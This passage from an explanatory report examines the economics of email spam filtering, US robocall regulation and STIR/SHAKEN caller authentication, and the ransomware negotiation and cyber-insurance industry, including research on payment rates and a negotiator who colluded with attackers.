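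Filtering also favors spam that earns more per delivered message. Storm's pharmacy campaign made less than $8 per million messages. At that rate, a spammer would have to send 6.4 billion messages to make the $50,000 that a criminal could get by tricking one company into paying a false invoice. This gives spammers a reason to switch from advertising to phishing, in which the sender tries to get a password or a payment by posing as someone the victim trusts. Kaspersky counted more than 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments in 2025, 15 percent more than the year before. That rise is consistent with this incentive, but one year's increase is weak evidence of a long-term shift.

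AI-written mail pushes further in the same direction. Spam's share of email was lower in 2025, when anyone could use a chatbot, than in 2017, so AI has not produced an obvious flood. That makes sense, because spammers could already send one text to millions of people, and writing it was never the main expense. AI makes it easy to send every victim a different, well-researched message. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues with about 100 participants, 54 percent of those who received phishing emails researched and written by an AI system clicked on the link. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12 percent for generic phishing emails.

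Such messages also weaken the evidence a content filter uses. If a fraudulent email uses the same words as a real one, every ratio in the Bayesian formula is close to 1, so multiplying by them barely changes the odds. Providers can use AI to look for subtler signs, but they also have to rely more on authentication and reputation. The companies that handle the most mail have the best reputation data.

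Email was already concentrated among large providers before AI could write it. Rao and Reiley attribute this partly to economies of scale in spam prevention, because a large provider can spread the cost of its filters over more users. It also sees new attacks sooner. Size also protects a provider from blocklists, because blocking Gmail, for example, would cut off too many real correspondents. Other mail servers cannot blocklist Gmail, Yahoo or Hotmail, according to MIT lecture notes on the economics of spam, and this makes hijacked accounts there valuable to spammers. A small provider with the same proportion of spammers among its customers doesn't have this protection.

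An honest newcomer can therefore fail to reach people without breaking any rule. A new mail server has no reputation, and its IP address may be close to one that a spammer used. The programmer Carlos Fenollosa ran his own server for 23 years and gave it up in 2022, complaining that big providers threw away his mail whatever he did. His is one case, but many others also end up paying a large company to carry their mail. Clubs and charities that keep their own mailing lists have to set up the authentication records and watch their complaint rates. A charity that writes to 6,000 Gmail users in a day reaches Google's limit if 18 of them click "report spam", perhaps because they have forgotten signing up. CAN-SPAM leaves providers free to refuse mail under their own policies, so the charity can appeal only to the company that blocked it.

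## Robocalls after the TRACED Act and caller authentication

American robocall law requires consent and lets recipients sue, as critics of the CAN-SPAM Act wanted a spam law to do. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids automated and prerecorded calls to mobile phones without the owner's consent, except in emergencies, and prerecorded advertising calls to home landlines without written consent. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 to $1,500 a call, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

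The National Do Not Call Registry followed in 2003 and covers live sales calls too. Telemarketers must stop calling a number within 31 days of its registration, unless the owner has agreed in writing to the calls or already does business with them. Most early users reported fewer calls, so the registry seems to have restrained companies that obey the law, but scammers ignore it. Internet calling also made it cheap to call Americans from anywhere in the world while displaying a false number, known as spoofing. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 banned spoofing with intent to defraud or harm, but Americans still received 4.4 billion robocalls in June 2019, according to Michigan Public's *Sick of robocalls and phone scams?* (2019).

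That December the TRACED Act became law. The House and Senate had passed it by a combined 514 votes to 4, according to *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The Act raised penalties for unlawful callers, but its main novelty was requiring phone companies to authenticate the numbers shown on caller ID and help trace illegal calls to their source. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, gave large carriers until June 2021 to install the authentication technology and nearly all others until the end of 2023.

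### One signed call

The technology is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of standards. It does for phone numbers roughly what SPF and DKIM do for email domains.

Suppose a pharmacy calls a patient to say that a prescription is ready. The pharmacy's phone company, known as the originating carrier, decides how far it can vouch for the call and picks one of three levels:

- A: the carrier knows the customer, and knows that the customer has a right to use the number shown.
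- B: the carrier knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number.
- C: the carrier can vouch for neither, often because the call reached it from another network, such as a foreign one.

The carrier puts the level, the phone number and its own name into a small digital record and signs it with a secret key. The record travels inside the message that sets up the call, together with the location of a matching public key, and other carriers along the route pass it on. The patient's carrier uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the number on the way. Its screening software then uses the level as one factor in whether to connect the call, label it "spam likely" or block it.

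A carrier needs a certificate for its key from one of 11 approved authorities, and it has to renew the certificate periodically. An industry body, STI-GA, sets the rules for these certificates, so it can expel a carrier from the system. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) records that many carriers joined or left during 2025 because of FCC orders.

A valid signature proves that a named carrier vouched for the number, but not that the caller is honest. A scammer who rents a real number under a registered company name can qualify for an A. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that authentication can show whether a number is fake but often not who is calling. Some carriers also award levels that their customers don't deserve. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reported that 17 percent of confirmed spoofed calls carried an A in the first half of 2026. One cause is the SIM box, a device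 that feeds calls into a mobile network as if they came from ordinary subscribers.

Signatures also get lost. They can travel only with calls set up over internet protocol, and many smaller carriers still run older switches that don't use it. A single old switch along the route strips the signature, even if the carriers at both ends have modern equipment. The patient's carrier then cannot tell the pharmacy's call from one that nobody signed. When the FCC asked for views on the system, eight commenters raised this problem and five complained of improper A ratings, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

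### How many calls are signed

In August 2026, 54.8 percent of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share that the telecom software company TransNexus had seen since it began publishing figures in 2021. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on calls received by hundreds of its customers, so the national share may differ.

The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. In 2025, the seven largest carriers signed 85 percent of the traffic they exchanged, and 93 percent of that signed traffic had A-level attestation. Between smaller carriers, 17.5 percent of traffic was signed (TNS, 2026), and that share had risen to only about 20 percent by mid-2026. TNS blames the cost of replacing old switches, which is plausible, although it also sells a service for replacing them.

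Counting companies instead of calls gives a similar result. Of the 9,242 phone companies that had filed with the FCC by late September 2025, 44 percent said they had fully installed the system, down from 47 percent a year earlier. Murray and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier claims were false. In January 2025 the FCC approved a $10,000 penalty for inaccurate filings, and two sizable companies then changed their answer from "complete" to "no implementation".

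The levels do carry some information. TransNexus identified 1.6 percent of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8 percent at level B and 7.8 percent at level C. But far more calls carry an A than a C. Out of every 10,000 calls in its data:

| Level | Calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 |
| B | 570 | 22 |
| C | 800 | 62 |
| No level recorded | 5,250 | 182 |

At least 138 of the 320 robocalls, or 43 percent, were signed, and 54 of them had the highest rating. A carrier that blocked every C-level call would stop 62 robocalls and 738 other calls.

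The signer's name may be more useful than the attestation letter. TransNexus ranked carriers by the share of robocalls among the calls they signed, and the ten worst gave an A to 71 percent of their calls. Receiving carriers that trust the letter will be fooled. They can instead keep a record of each signer and discount the worst ones, much as email providers score domains.

### Are robocalls rising or falling?

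Most American robocall statistics come from YouMail, a call-blocking company that counts the robocalls aimed at its users and extrapolates to the whole country. It publishes a total and a smaller figure for telemarketing and scams. *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) estimated that the month's calls included 1.60 billion notifications, 0.64 billion payment reminders and 2.02 billion telemarketing or scam calls. The last group is usually called "unwanted", though some telemarketing is lawful.

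| Period | All robocalls | Telemarketing and scams |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2019 | 58.5 billion | – |
| Whole of 2025 | 52.5 billion | 29.6 billion |
| June 2025 | 4.4 billion | 2.7 billion |
| June 2026 | 4.25 billion | 2.02 billion |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.13 billion |

The total number of robocalls fell by 10 percent between 2019 and 2025 and was flat from 2024 to 2025. But telemarketing and scam calls rose from an average of 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, a six-year high and slightly more than in 2019.

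The pattern reversed in 2026, with total robocalls up and telemarketing and scam calls down. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) correctly reports the total, but telemarketing and scam calls that month were about 14 percent below their 2025 average. In June they were 25 percent below the 2.7 billion that Telecompetitor's *Robocalls fall since May, up since last June* (2025) gives for June 2025. Total calls hardly changed between those two Junes, so the remaining calls must have grown by about 30 percent. Pharmacies and lenders may have called that much more, or YouMail may have changed how it sorts calls, which would make part of the fall an artefact.

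Some sources also label the figures loosely, which adds to the confusion. AARP, the organization for older Americans, gives the robocall totals for 2019 and 2025 but calls them scam calls. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) describes the 29.6 billion as calls and texts, but that figure closely matches YouMail's count of telemarketing and scam calls alone, which Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* puts at nearly 30 billion a year.

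A drop in calls does not necessarily reduce losses. The average loss among people who lost money to a scam call rose from $3,690 in the first half of 2025 to $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Murray and colleagues and WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026).

### Fines and disconnections

The FCC can fine robocallers but cannot go to court to collect. It has to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, which often cannot find the offender or has more urgent cases. The FCC referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. In 2024 the department won a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man for thousands of spoofed calls. It also settled with a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls, but the settlement suspended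 the $10 million penalty because the company could not pay.

Cutting off carriers has proved easier than collecting fines. Every carrier must describe its safeguards in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other carriers may not accept calls from one that isn't listed, so removal disconnects a company from the American phone network. In December 2024 the FCC warned 2,411 companies about deficient filings. In August 2025 it removed 185 that had turned up in investigations of illegal calls, and then about 1,200 more.

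In a traceback investigation, an industry group asks the carrier that delivered a suspicious call which carrier handed it over, then asks that carrier the same question, and continues back to the source. Carriers have 24 hours to answer. If the call still carries its authentication signature, the search is shorter because the signature identifies the carrier that signed the call.

It is hard to say whether the removals reduced robocalls. The total had peaked in April 2025 and was already falling in August, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in November 2025* (2025). The warnings issued the previous December may have contributed, but so may many other things. Most of the removed companies had paperwork failures, which do not show that they carried many illegal calls.

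Cutting off robocallers through their phone companies is also harder than cutting off spammers through the few banks that served them. More than 9,000 phone companies remained in the database after the removals, so a robocaller who loses one carrier has many others to try.

Courts have meanwhile narrowed the rules on callers. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator, which leaves out many systems that dial from a stored list. The restrictions on prerecorded calls still apply. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule three days before it was due to start. The rule would have required separate consent for each seller. It was aimed at websites where a person who asks for one insurance quote "consents" to calls from a long list of sellers. The FCC has also delayed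 until January 2027 a requirement that a company end all its automated calls and texts to a person who sends one "stop" message.

Much of the FCC's work in 2026 consisted of proposals, which bind nobody until it adopts final rules. In April it asked how carriers should verify their customers' identities. In May, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) proposed setting stricter conditions for an A-level attestation, ending several exemptions and requiring carriers to look more closely at the companies that send them traffic. In July the FCC made a third proposal, about the database.

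The FCC acted more directly in a few cases. In late August it ordered six companies to fix their safeguards or lose access to the network. They were among 37 that state attorneys general had warned a year earlier, and the states have since turned to four of the largest intermediate carriers, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026). In September the FCC published guides that show people how to turn on their phones' blocking tools, a small instance of what Garland calls responsibilization.

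On November 19 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers, as Mack reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). The decision also restricts providers that use equipment from Huawei and ZTE, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). The FCC cited both espionage and robocalls as reasons. The ban removes three possible sources of numbers, but robocallers can still get them through thousands of other companies, so a large drop in calls would be surprising.

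### Who earns money from the calls

A call often passes through several carriers, and each typically charges the one before it. A carrier that accepts scam calls is therefore paid for them. One provider routed 17.3 million calls in a day, according to figures Megaw cites. If it kept a tenth of a cent per call (an invented price), it would have earned $17,300 that day, while the people who answered bore any losses.

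This is the same externality as in the example of the invented bank, and it may help explain the gap between large and small carriers. AT&T and Verizon each have millions of subscribers who complain about robocalls, so they gain something by blocking them, while a small wholesaler that only passes calls along has no subscribers and lacks that incentive.

Other companies earn money because the calls continue. Some blocking apps charge a subscription. Screening companies sell their software to carriers, and some also sell "branded calling", which displays a business's name so that wary customers will answer. Several of these companies also publish the statistics the debate relies on. They gain little by playing down the threat, though that is no reason to think their figures are false.

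The TRACED Act gave carriers duties without making them generally responsible for victims' losses, so it hasn't fully tested whether robocalls would shrink if the loss fell on a party able to prevent them. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, a bill before Congress, would come closer to testing this. Its Senate version would require phone companies to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls, and the bond could help compensate consumers. Insurers would then have a reason to vet the carriers they backed. The Congressional Research Service points out that the cost could burden small carriers and take money from the upgrades they need to sign calls.

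### Partial success and the move to texts

There is a reasonable case that the policy worked in part. Americans received fewer robocalls in 2025 than in 2019, even though calling had become cheaper and AI had made it easy to imitate a voice. Without the law there might have been many more. Spoofed and high-volume illegal robocalls fell by about 11 percent between 2021 and 2022, after the large carriers had begun to sign calls, and the Congressional Research Service reports that STIR/SHAKEN has been credited with the drop. Calls with an A-level attestation are less likely to be robocalls. The FCC concluded in its December 2025 review that the technology works when carriers install it as designed.

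Nobody has measured the effect of these measures on the number of calls people receive, which is the weak point in this case. The Congressional Research Service says the effect is difficult to pinpoint because call volumes rise and fall anyway. One commissioner described "uneven results that undermine consumer trust in verified calls" in a statement published with the FCC's May proposal (FCC, 2026).

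Regulators also still have trouble reaching callers abroad. A large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, start overseas, where many scammers work from organized compounds. But their calls have to enter the country through an American gateway carrier, which the FCC can find and disconnect. Regulators had no comparable way to cut off the hijacked computers that sent spam, and this is the strongest reason to expect more from robocall policy than from CAN-SPAM.

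Scammers could also switch to text messages. Robokiller, a blocking company, estimates that automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. It has not collected data since a sale in 2024. The timing fits a shift away from calls, though texting might have grown anyway. The law generally treats texts as calls, so consent rules apply to them, but STIR/SHAKEN does not cover them. The FCC declined to require authentication for texts because the technology was immature, and it has no database of text providers from which to remove offenders. Its rules for blocking texts do not cover iMessage or WhatsApp.

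In 2025 Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams, and the scammers most often made contact by automated text. The legal definition of a robocall leaves another gap. The FCC ruled in 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial", so a mass campaign that uses one needs consent. But a criminal who clones a grandson's voice and dials one grandmother by hand is probably not making a robocall. Fraud law still applies to that call, but if the number isn't spoofed, the caller authentication signature will be valid.

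## How negotiators and insurers made ransom payment a routine business

Email filters and call blockers keep offenders away from their targets, but a ransomware victim often negotiates with the offender for days before agreeing on a price. Lawyers, investigators, negotiators and insurers all earn money by helping the victim.

### From the note on the screen to the insurance claim

Suppose that staff at a manufacturer with cyber insurance find that their files won't open. A note on each screen gives the address of a chat page and warns that the attackers have also copied the company's data. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) describes what an insured company typically does next. The study, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on 65 interviews, mostly with people in insurance and computer security.

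The manufacturer first calls the hotline named in its policy. A law firm or an outside claims handler usually answers, though some insurers run the line themselves. Whoever takes the call judges how serious the attack is and recommends firms from the insurer's panel, a list of approved suppliers that have typically agreed to reduced or fixed rates.

A lawyer then coordinates the response. This practice dates from the early 2010s, when the main worry was lawsuits over stolen personal data. Legal privilege can keep the investigation's findings from opponents in court. For the same reason, lawyers discourage formal written reports, so insurers find it hard to learn from past cases.

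The incident-response firm works out how the attackers got in, what they copied and which backups survive, and it restores the systems. It also looks for a way to unlock the files for free, because security researchers or the police sometimes already have the key.

A negotiator from the same firm or another specialist opens the chat. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) quotes a transcript in which a gang called Akira asked for $1,000,000, offered to unlock two or three files as proof that its key worked, and invited a counteroffer. Delay tends to help the victim. A director at a recovery firm told MacColl and colleagues that putting off the decision by even a few days makes payment less likely.

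Before a ransom is paid, a payment firm checks whether the gang is under American or British sanctions, because an insurer cannot reimburse a payment to a suspected sanctioned group. The firm compares the gang's behavior with that of known groups, but the results are often inconclusive. A reinsurance executive said that when nobody can tell who the attackers are, people tend to treat them as not sanctioned.

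The payment firm then buys the cryptocurrency and sends it, and the gang supplies a decryption program. The manufacturer claims the ransom back from its insurer, along with income lost during the shutdown and the specialists' fees. Many policies require the insurer's written consent before the victim pays. Insurers call payment a last resort, but few policies define what that means, and they seem to rarely refuse consent unless the payment might breach sanctions. "I've yet to see an insurer say, 'no, we disagree'," one American broker said.

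### How the two industries grew together

In the winter of 2013, the CryptoLocker ransomware infected an estimated 234,000 computers and brought in about $30 million over two months, or less than $130 per computer. Gangs of that period charged all their victims the same price, so there was nothing to negotiate. Around 2016 they began to attack organizations instead of individuals, and an organization with thousands of locked computers can pay far more than a person with one.

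From about 2018, attackers divided up the work in an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. Developers maintain the software and rent it to affiliates, who break into networks and hand over a share of each ransom. Greig (2026) reports in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* that Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian living in Barcelona, paid the administrators of the Nefilim group 20 percent of what he extorted. Another group, Conti, had between 65 and 100 salaried employees and its own human-resources staff.

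In late 2019 a group called Maze added data-theft extortion, a demand for payment to keep stolen data unpublished, to its attacks. Backups don't protect against that threat. Within little more than a year, 70 percent of the attacks Coveware tracked involved such a threat.

Coveware is one of the specialist firms that emerged over the same years to work for victims. It calculates that the average ransom rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Much of the increase comes from gangs choosing larger victims, so it does not mean that a given company would now pay 190 times as much.

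Insurance brought these firms a steady supply of clients. Insurers first covered online extortion under kidnap policies, but by 2020 all 35 standalone cyber policies that the OECD examined included it. Insurers' panels sent the work to a handful of firms, which between them have handled thousands of attacks and track which gangs deliver working keys. A small company that has never dealt with an extortionist gets that knowledge through its policy. The early years were less disciplined. Another recovery specialist called them a "wild west" and recalled companies paying when they still had other options.

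### A negotiation in six stages

Most research has treated payment as a single yes-or-no choice. Meurs and colleagues break it into six decisions:

1. The attacker decides whether to bargain at all. Cheap, automated attacks name a fixed price. A victim who looks rich gets a way to make contact and a high opening demand.
2. The victim decides whether to reply.
3. The attacker decides whether to offer a discount.
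4. The attacker decides how large the discount will be.
5. The victim decides whether to pay.
6. After payment, the attacker decides whether to keep the bargain or demand more.

They tested the model on 481 successful attacks on organizations from 2019 through 2022, taken from the files of the Dutch police and an incident-response company. For the bargaining, they used 237 chat transcripts from 23 gangs.

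In the incident data, victims were more likely to pay after a high opening demand and a discount than when they faced a low fixed price. The researchers explain this as filtering. Victims that reach the later stages tend to have money, expert advice and no easy way to recover, all of which were true before anyone offered a discount. The researchers add that a reduction from a frightening first figure may also feel like a good deal.

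Working backups made the biggest difference. *Ransomware Economics*, an earlier paper on the same attacks by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, gives the raw rates. Of the victims who could restore everything from backups, 11 percent paid, compared with 27 percent of those who had no backups. Victims whose backups turned out to be useless paid most often, at 58 percent. This is probably because companies that make backups usually have data worth protecting, and so have more to lose, rather than because the broken backups themselves led them to pay.

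In the chat transcripts, discounts and payments both became more common as the conversation went on:

| Messages exchanged | Chats | Attacker gave a discount | Median discount | Victim paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 42% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 58% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 66% | 45% |

A victim who has already decided to pay has a reason to keep talking until the price comes down, so a link between talking and paying doesn't show that talking makes victims pay. In the Dutch incidents, where the researchers measured negotiations in days, the longer ones were less likely to end in payment. Victims who exchange many messages are probably interested in paying, whereas those who let a negotiation run for many days are probably stalling, perhaps while they rebuild their systems.

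Gangs also differ in how they bargain. LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of about 8 percent, and 3 of its 45 victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of between 22 and 41 percent, and about a third of their victims paid. If the transcripts are representative, LockBit's rigid pricing cost it money. They may not be, because the chats either leaked or were published by the gangs, and a gang has more reason to publish a chat when the victim refuses to pay.

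### What victims get for their money

Most of the Dutch victims who paid got what they paid for, though, as governments often warn, paying guarantees nothing. Of the 119 who paid, 3 never received a key, and 8 received one that came late or only partly worked. At least 9 faced a further demand. These problems are probably undercounted, because police files do not always record what happened after payment.

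The failures could be expensive. One company paid €10,000, after which the attackers announced that this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The company had no backups. It refused, and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. (The researchers altered the sums slightly to protect the victims' identities.)

Gangs have a commercial reason to keep their word, because response firms remember the ones that cheat and advise later clients accordingly. In 2020 a manufacturer bargained a ransom down from €38,000 to €22,000 but received only one of the three keys it needed. It got the other two without paying more by pointing out that the episode would damage the gang's reputation.

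A victim can test a decryption key but cannot verify that a gang has deleted every copy of stolen data. Some negotiators told MacColl and colleagues that they therefore advise against paying only to prevent publication of the data.

When gangs reliably deliver what they promise, victims can treat the ransom as the price of a service, which is a strong sign of normalization. This reliability helps the individual company but may well harm everyone else. Meurs and colleagues point out that researchers recommend undermining trust between buyers and sellers in other kinds of cybercrime. Ransom negotiators instead strengthen trust between victims and gangs when they reward the reliable gangs.

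### The case against insurers, and their defence

Critics of cyber insurance argue that it makes ransoms too easy to pay. An insured victim has ready money, and an insurer may prefer a ransom to a longer, more expensive shutdown. The best-known example is an attack on the local government of Lake City, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica reported on in 2019. According to its article, the insurer compared the costs and recommended paying. A city spokesperson said, "our insurance company made the decision for us".

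Someone directly involved in the Lake City case disputed this account in an interview with MacColl and colleagues. The interviewee said that the insurer attended none of the decision meetings and that the advice came from an outside lawyer. So many people were on the calls, according to the interviewee, that city officials mixed them up.

That defence is only partly convincing. Insured victims usually find their lawyer through the insurer's hotline or panel, so an insurer can influence the advice indirectly. MacColl and colleagues accept that panel firms may reflect insurers' preferences, but found "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay. Nearly all their interviewees said that insurers do not tell victims what to do.

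Thirty of the 65 interviewees worked in the insurance industry, which had an obvious interest in what the study found. Yet even incident responders who blamed insurers for the growth of ransomware said they had never seen an insurer push a client to pay. The interviews took place in late 2021 and early 2022, after insurers had become stricter, and the study leaves open whether insurance encouraged more payments in earlier years.

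### Why insured victims can pay more without paying more often

At first sight the Dutch figures contradict the RUSI study:

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Victims who paid | 33 (44%) | 75 (24%) |
| Average ransom among those who paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |

Insured organizations were a fifth of these victims and paid 70 percent of the money. But they also differed from the uninsured in other ways, such as size. To allow for this, Meurs and colleagues used what statisticians call a hurdle model, which treats a ransom as the result of two separate steps:

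expected ransom = chance of paying × average ransom among those who pay

One equation estimates the chance that a victim pays, and another estimates the amount paid, using data only from victims who paid. Both account for the victim's revenue, the state of its backups, whether the attackers stole data, the year, and whether the case came from the police, the response company or both.

In the first equation, the effect of insurance on the chance of paying disappeared. In the second, insurance had a coefficient of 1.03 on a logarithmic scale, which means that insured victims who paid a ransom paid about 2.8 times as much as similar uninsured ones (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8). Data theft also had no clear effect on whether victims paid, but victims whose data was stolen paid about 4.4 times as much when they did pay.

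The gap of 44 to 24 percent probably vanishes largely because of who hires a response firm. Of the victims known only from police files, 21 percent paid, compared with 52 percent of those in the response company's files. Suppose that half of all victims who hire a firm pay, and a fifth of those who don't, whether or not they have insurance. If 80 of 100 insured victims hire a firm, 40 of them pay, as do 4 of the other 20, for a total of 44. If 10 of 100 uninsured victims hire a firm, 5 of them pay, as do 18 of the other 90, for a total of 23. These invented numbers closely reproduce the Dutch gap, even though insurance doesn't change anyone's decision to pay once they have chosen whether to hire a firm.

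This does not rule out an effect of insurance, because a policy is often the reason a victim hires a firm. If the firm then makes payment easier, insurance has indirectly raised the number of payments, and a model that holds the firm constant will miss this effect. The Dutch data cannot distinguish this from the possibility that victims hire firms mainly because their attacks are severe, in which case severity, not insurance, explains the payments.

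The estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, insurance could have done anything from cutting the odds of paying by two-thirds to nearly doubling them. The 2025 paper again finds no effect of insurance on whether victims pay, but it uses the same 481 attacks, so it adds little independent support.

The finding on amounts is firmer. If one victim in four pays, insured or not, and the uninsured victims who pay give €100,000 each, an attack on an uninsured victim brings in €25,000 on average. Insured victims who pay give 2.8 times as much, so an attack on an insured victim brings in €70,000 on average. Insurance can therefore make ransomware more profitable even if it doesn't make victims more likely to pay.

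The larger ransoms have several possible explanations. Victims may bargain less hard when an insurer is paying. Organizations that depend heavily on their computers may be more likely to buy insurance, and the model does not measure that dependence. Gangs also look for the insurance policy itself. A leaked Conti training manual told affiliates to search stolen files for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting", and a study of more than 700 negotiations by the security company NCC Group found that a stolen policy severely limits a negotiator's options. That finding is consistent with the smaller discounts that insured victims received in the Dutch data.

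There is less evidence that gangs choose victims because they have insurance. A member of REvil did call insured companies "one of the tastiest morsels" in an interview. But criminals who sell access to hacked networks usually advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue, and seldom mention insurance.

Insurance can also make it easier to refuse to pay. A policy that covers lost income lets a company stay closed longer while it rebuilds. Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, found opinion divided on whether insured victims pay more often. In their model, either view can be right, depending on how badly an attack disrupts the business and whether the attackers have taken sensitive data.

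A ransom payment helps fund attacks on other organizations. This is an externality, because the victim and its insurer don't bear all the harm the payment causes.

### Insurers become stricter

For most of the 2010s, insurers competed for customers by lowering prices and asking few questions. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that a company with the worst security imaginable could say so on its application and still get a policy. Ransomware claims among clients of the insurance broker Aon then rose by 323 percent between early 2019 and the end of 2021, and cyber insurance became unprofitable for many of the largest American insurers.

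From early 2021 insurers raised premiums and capped what they would pay for ransomware. To get coverage, nearly all applicants now needed off-site backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some insurers scanned applicants' networks from outside and refused to cover any company with an open remote-access port until the company closed it.

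Because these conditions make a company harder to break into and quicker to recover, they may do more against ransomware than any rule about payment. But nobody had measured their effect when the RUSI study came out, and insurers could not verify many of the answers on their forms. The conditions also had limited reach, since in a 2023 British government survey 30 percent of businesses had some form of cyber cover and only 7 percent had a dedicated policy.

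In May 2021 the French insurer AXA said it would stop selling new policies in France that reimburse ransoms, after French officials criticized the practice. Few competitors followed. France kept such cover legal, but since April 2023 victims of cyberattacks have had to file a complaint within 72 hours to receive an insurance payout.

Premiums began to fall again in 2023 as insurers competed for business. Competition had weakened security checks once before, so insurers may drop the conditions they set in 2021 if prices stay low for long. But ransomware claims are still large enough to give insurers a reason to keep those conditions. The insurer Coalition put its average ransomware claim at $292,000 in 2024.

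Meurs and colleagues suggest changes aimed directly at the size of ransoms. An insurer could offer more cover for lost income than for extortion, or require the victim to pay part of any ransom. Either would make paying less attractive without ruining a company that has no other way to recover.

### Negotiators who worked for the other side

A ransom negotiator may learn what a client can afford, what its insurance covers and how badly it needs its files. This information would be very useful to the attackers.

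Angelo Martino negotiated for DigitalMint, an American firm that handles ransom payments for victims (TechSpot, *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers*). While he worked there, he secretly helped affiliates of the BlackCat ransomware group extort his own clients (eSecurity Planet, *Ransomware Negotiator Angelo Martino Gets 70 Months*, 2026). Officials said he helped take more than $75 million from victims (Holt, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*, 2026).

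Martino also joined two other security professionals, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg, in using BlackCat's software to attack American companies in 2023. One victim paid them about $1.2 million, which they laundered and split, according to Сизов (2026), in *Переговірника з питань програм-вимагачів у Флориді засудили за допомогу банді*. All three went to prison. In July 2026 a court sentenced Martino to 70 months, and the government seized more than $10 million in cryptocurrency and other assets. Stryzhak, the Nefilim affiliate, received the same sentence that October for attacks on hospitals, governments and businesses.

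The case shows how much clients have to trust their negotiators, although such cases are rare and one conspiracy does not show that negotiators commonly collude with gangs. Three years earlier, MacColl and colleagues had warned that response firms varied widely in quality and that no agreed rules governed negotiations. At least one firm reportedly took a percentage of every ransom it paid, so it earned more when its clients paid more. MacColl and colleagues urged insurers to demand written evidence of how each negotiation was conducted, and governments to consider licensing the firms that send ransom payments.

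## The turn against paying ransoms

Hotlines, negotiators and insurance made it easier to pay a ransom, yet over the same years more victims refused. In early 2019, about 85 percent of victims in Coveware's cases paid. By the third quarter of 2025, only 23 percent did, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). The share fell to another low in the second quarter of 2026. When attackers only stole data and locked nothing, 15 percent of victims paid that quarter, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, down from 19 percent three quarters earlier.

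Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that 28 percent of victims worldwide paid in 2025, its lowest figure so far. Attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50 percent that year. But The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) shows that the total paid hardly changed. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024, then raised this to $892 million as it traced more payments. Its first count for 2025 was about $820 million, which it expects to reach $900 million. Although a smaller share of victims paid, the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565.

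Total ransom payments are hard to check. Chainalysis and others put worldwide payments in 2023 at just over $1 billion. Yet a senior American official said that victims in the United States alone had paid $1.5 billion between May 2022 and June 2023, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Outsiders cannot easily settle such conflicts because, as *Showing the Receipts* (2024) explains, few people publish the cryptocurrency addresses that received ransoms. Public records therefore cover far less money than the private tracing firms report.

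### Why the payment rates differ

*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, gives a much higher rate. It covered 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries whose organizations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. Of the organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48 percent paid the ransom.

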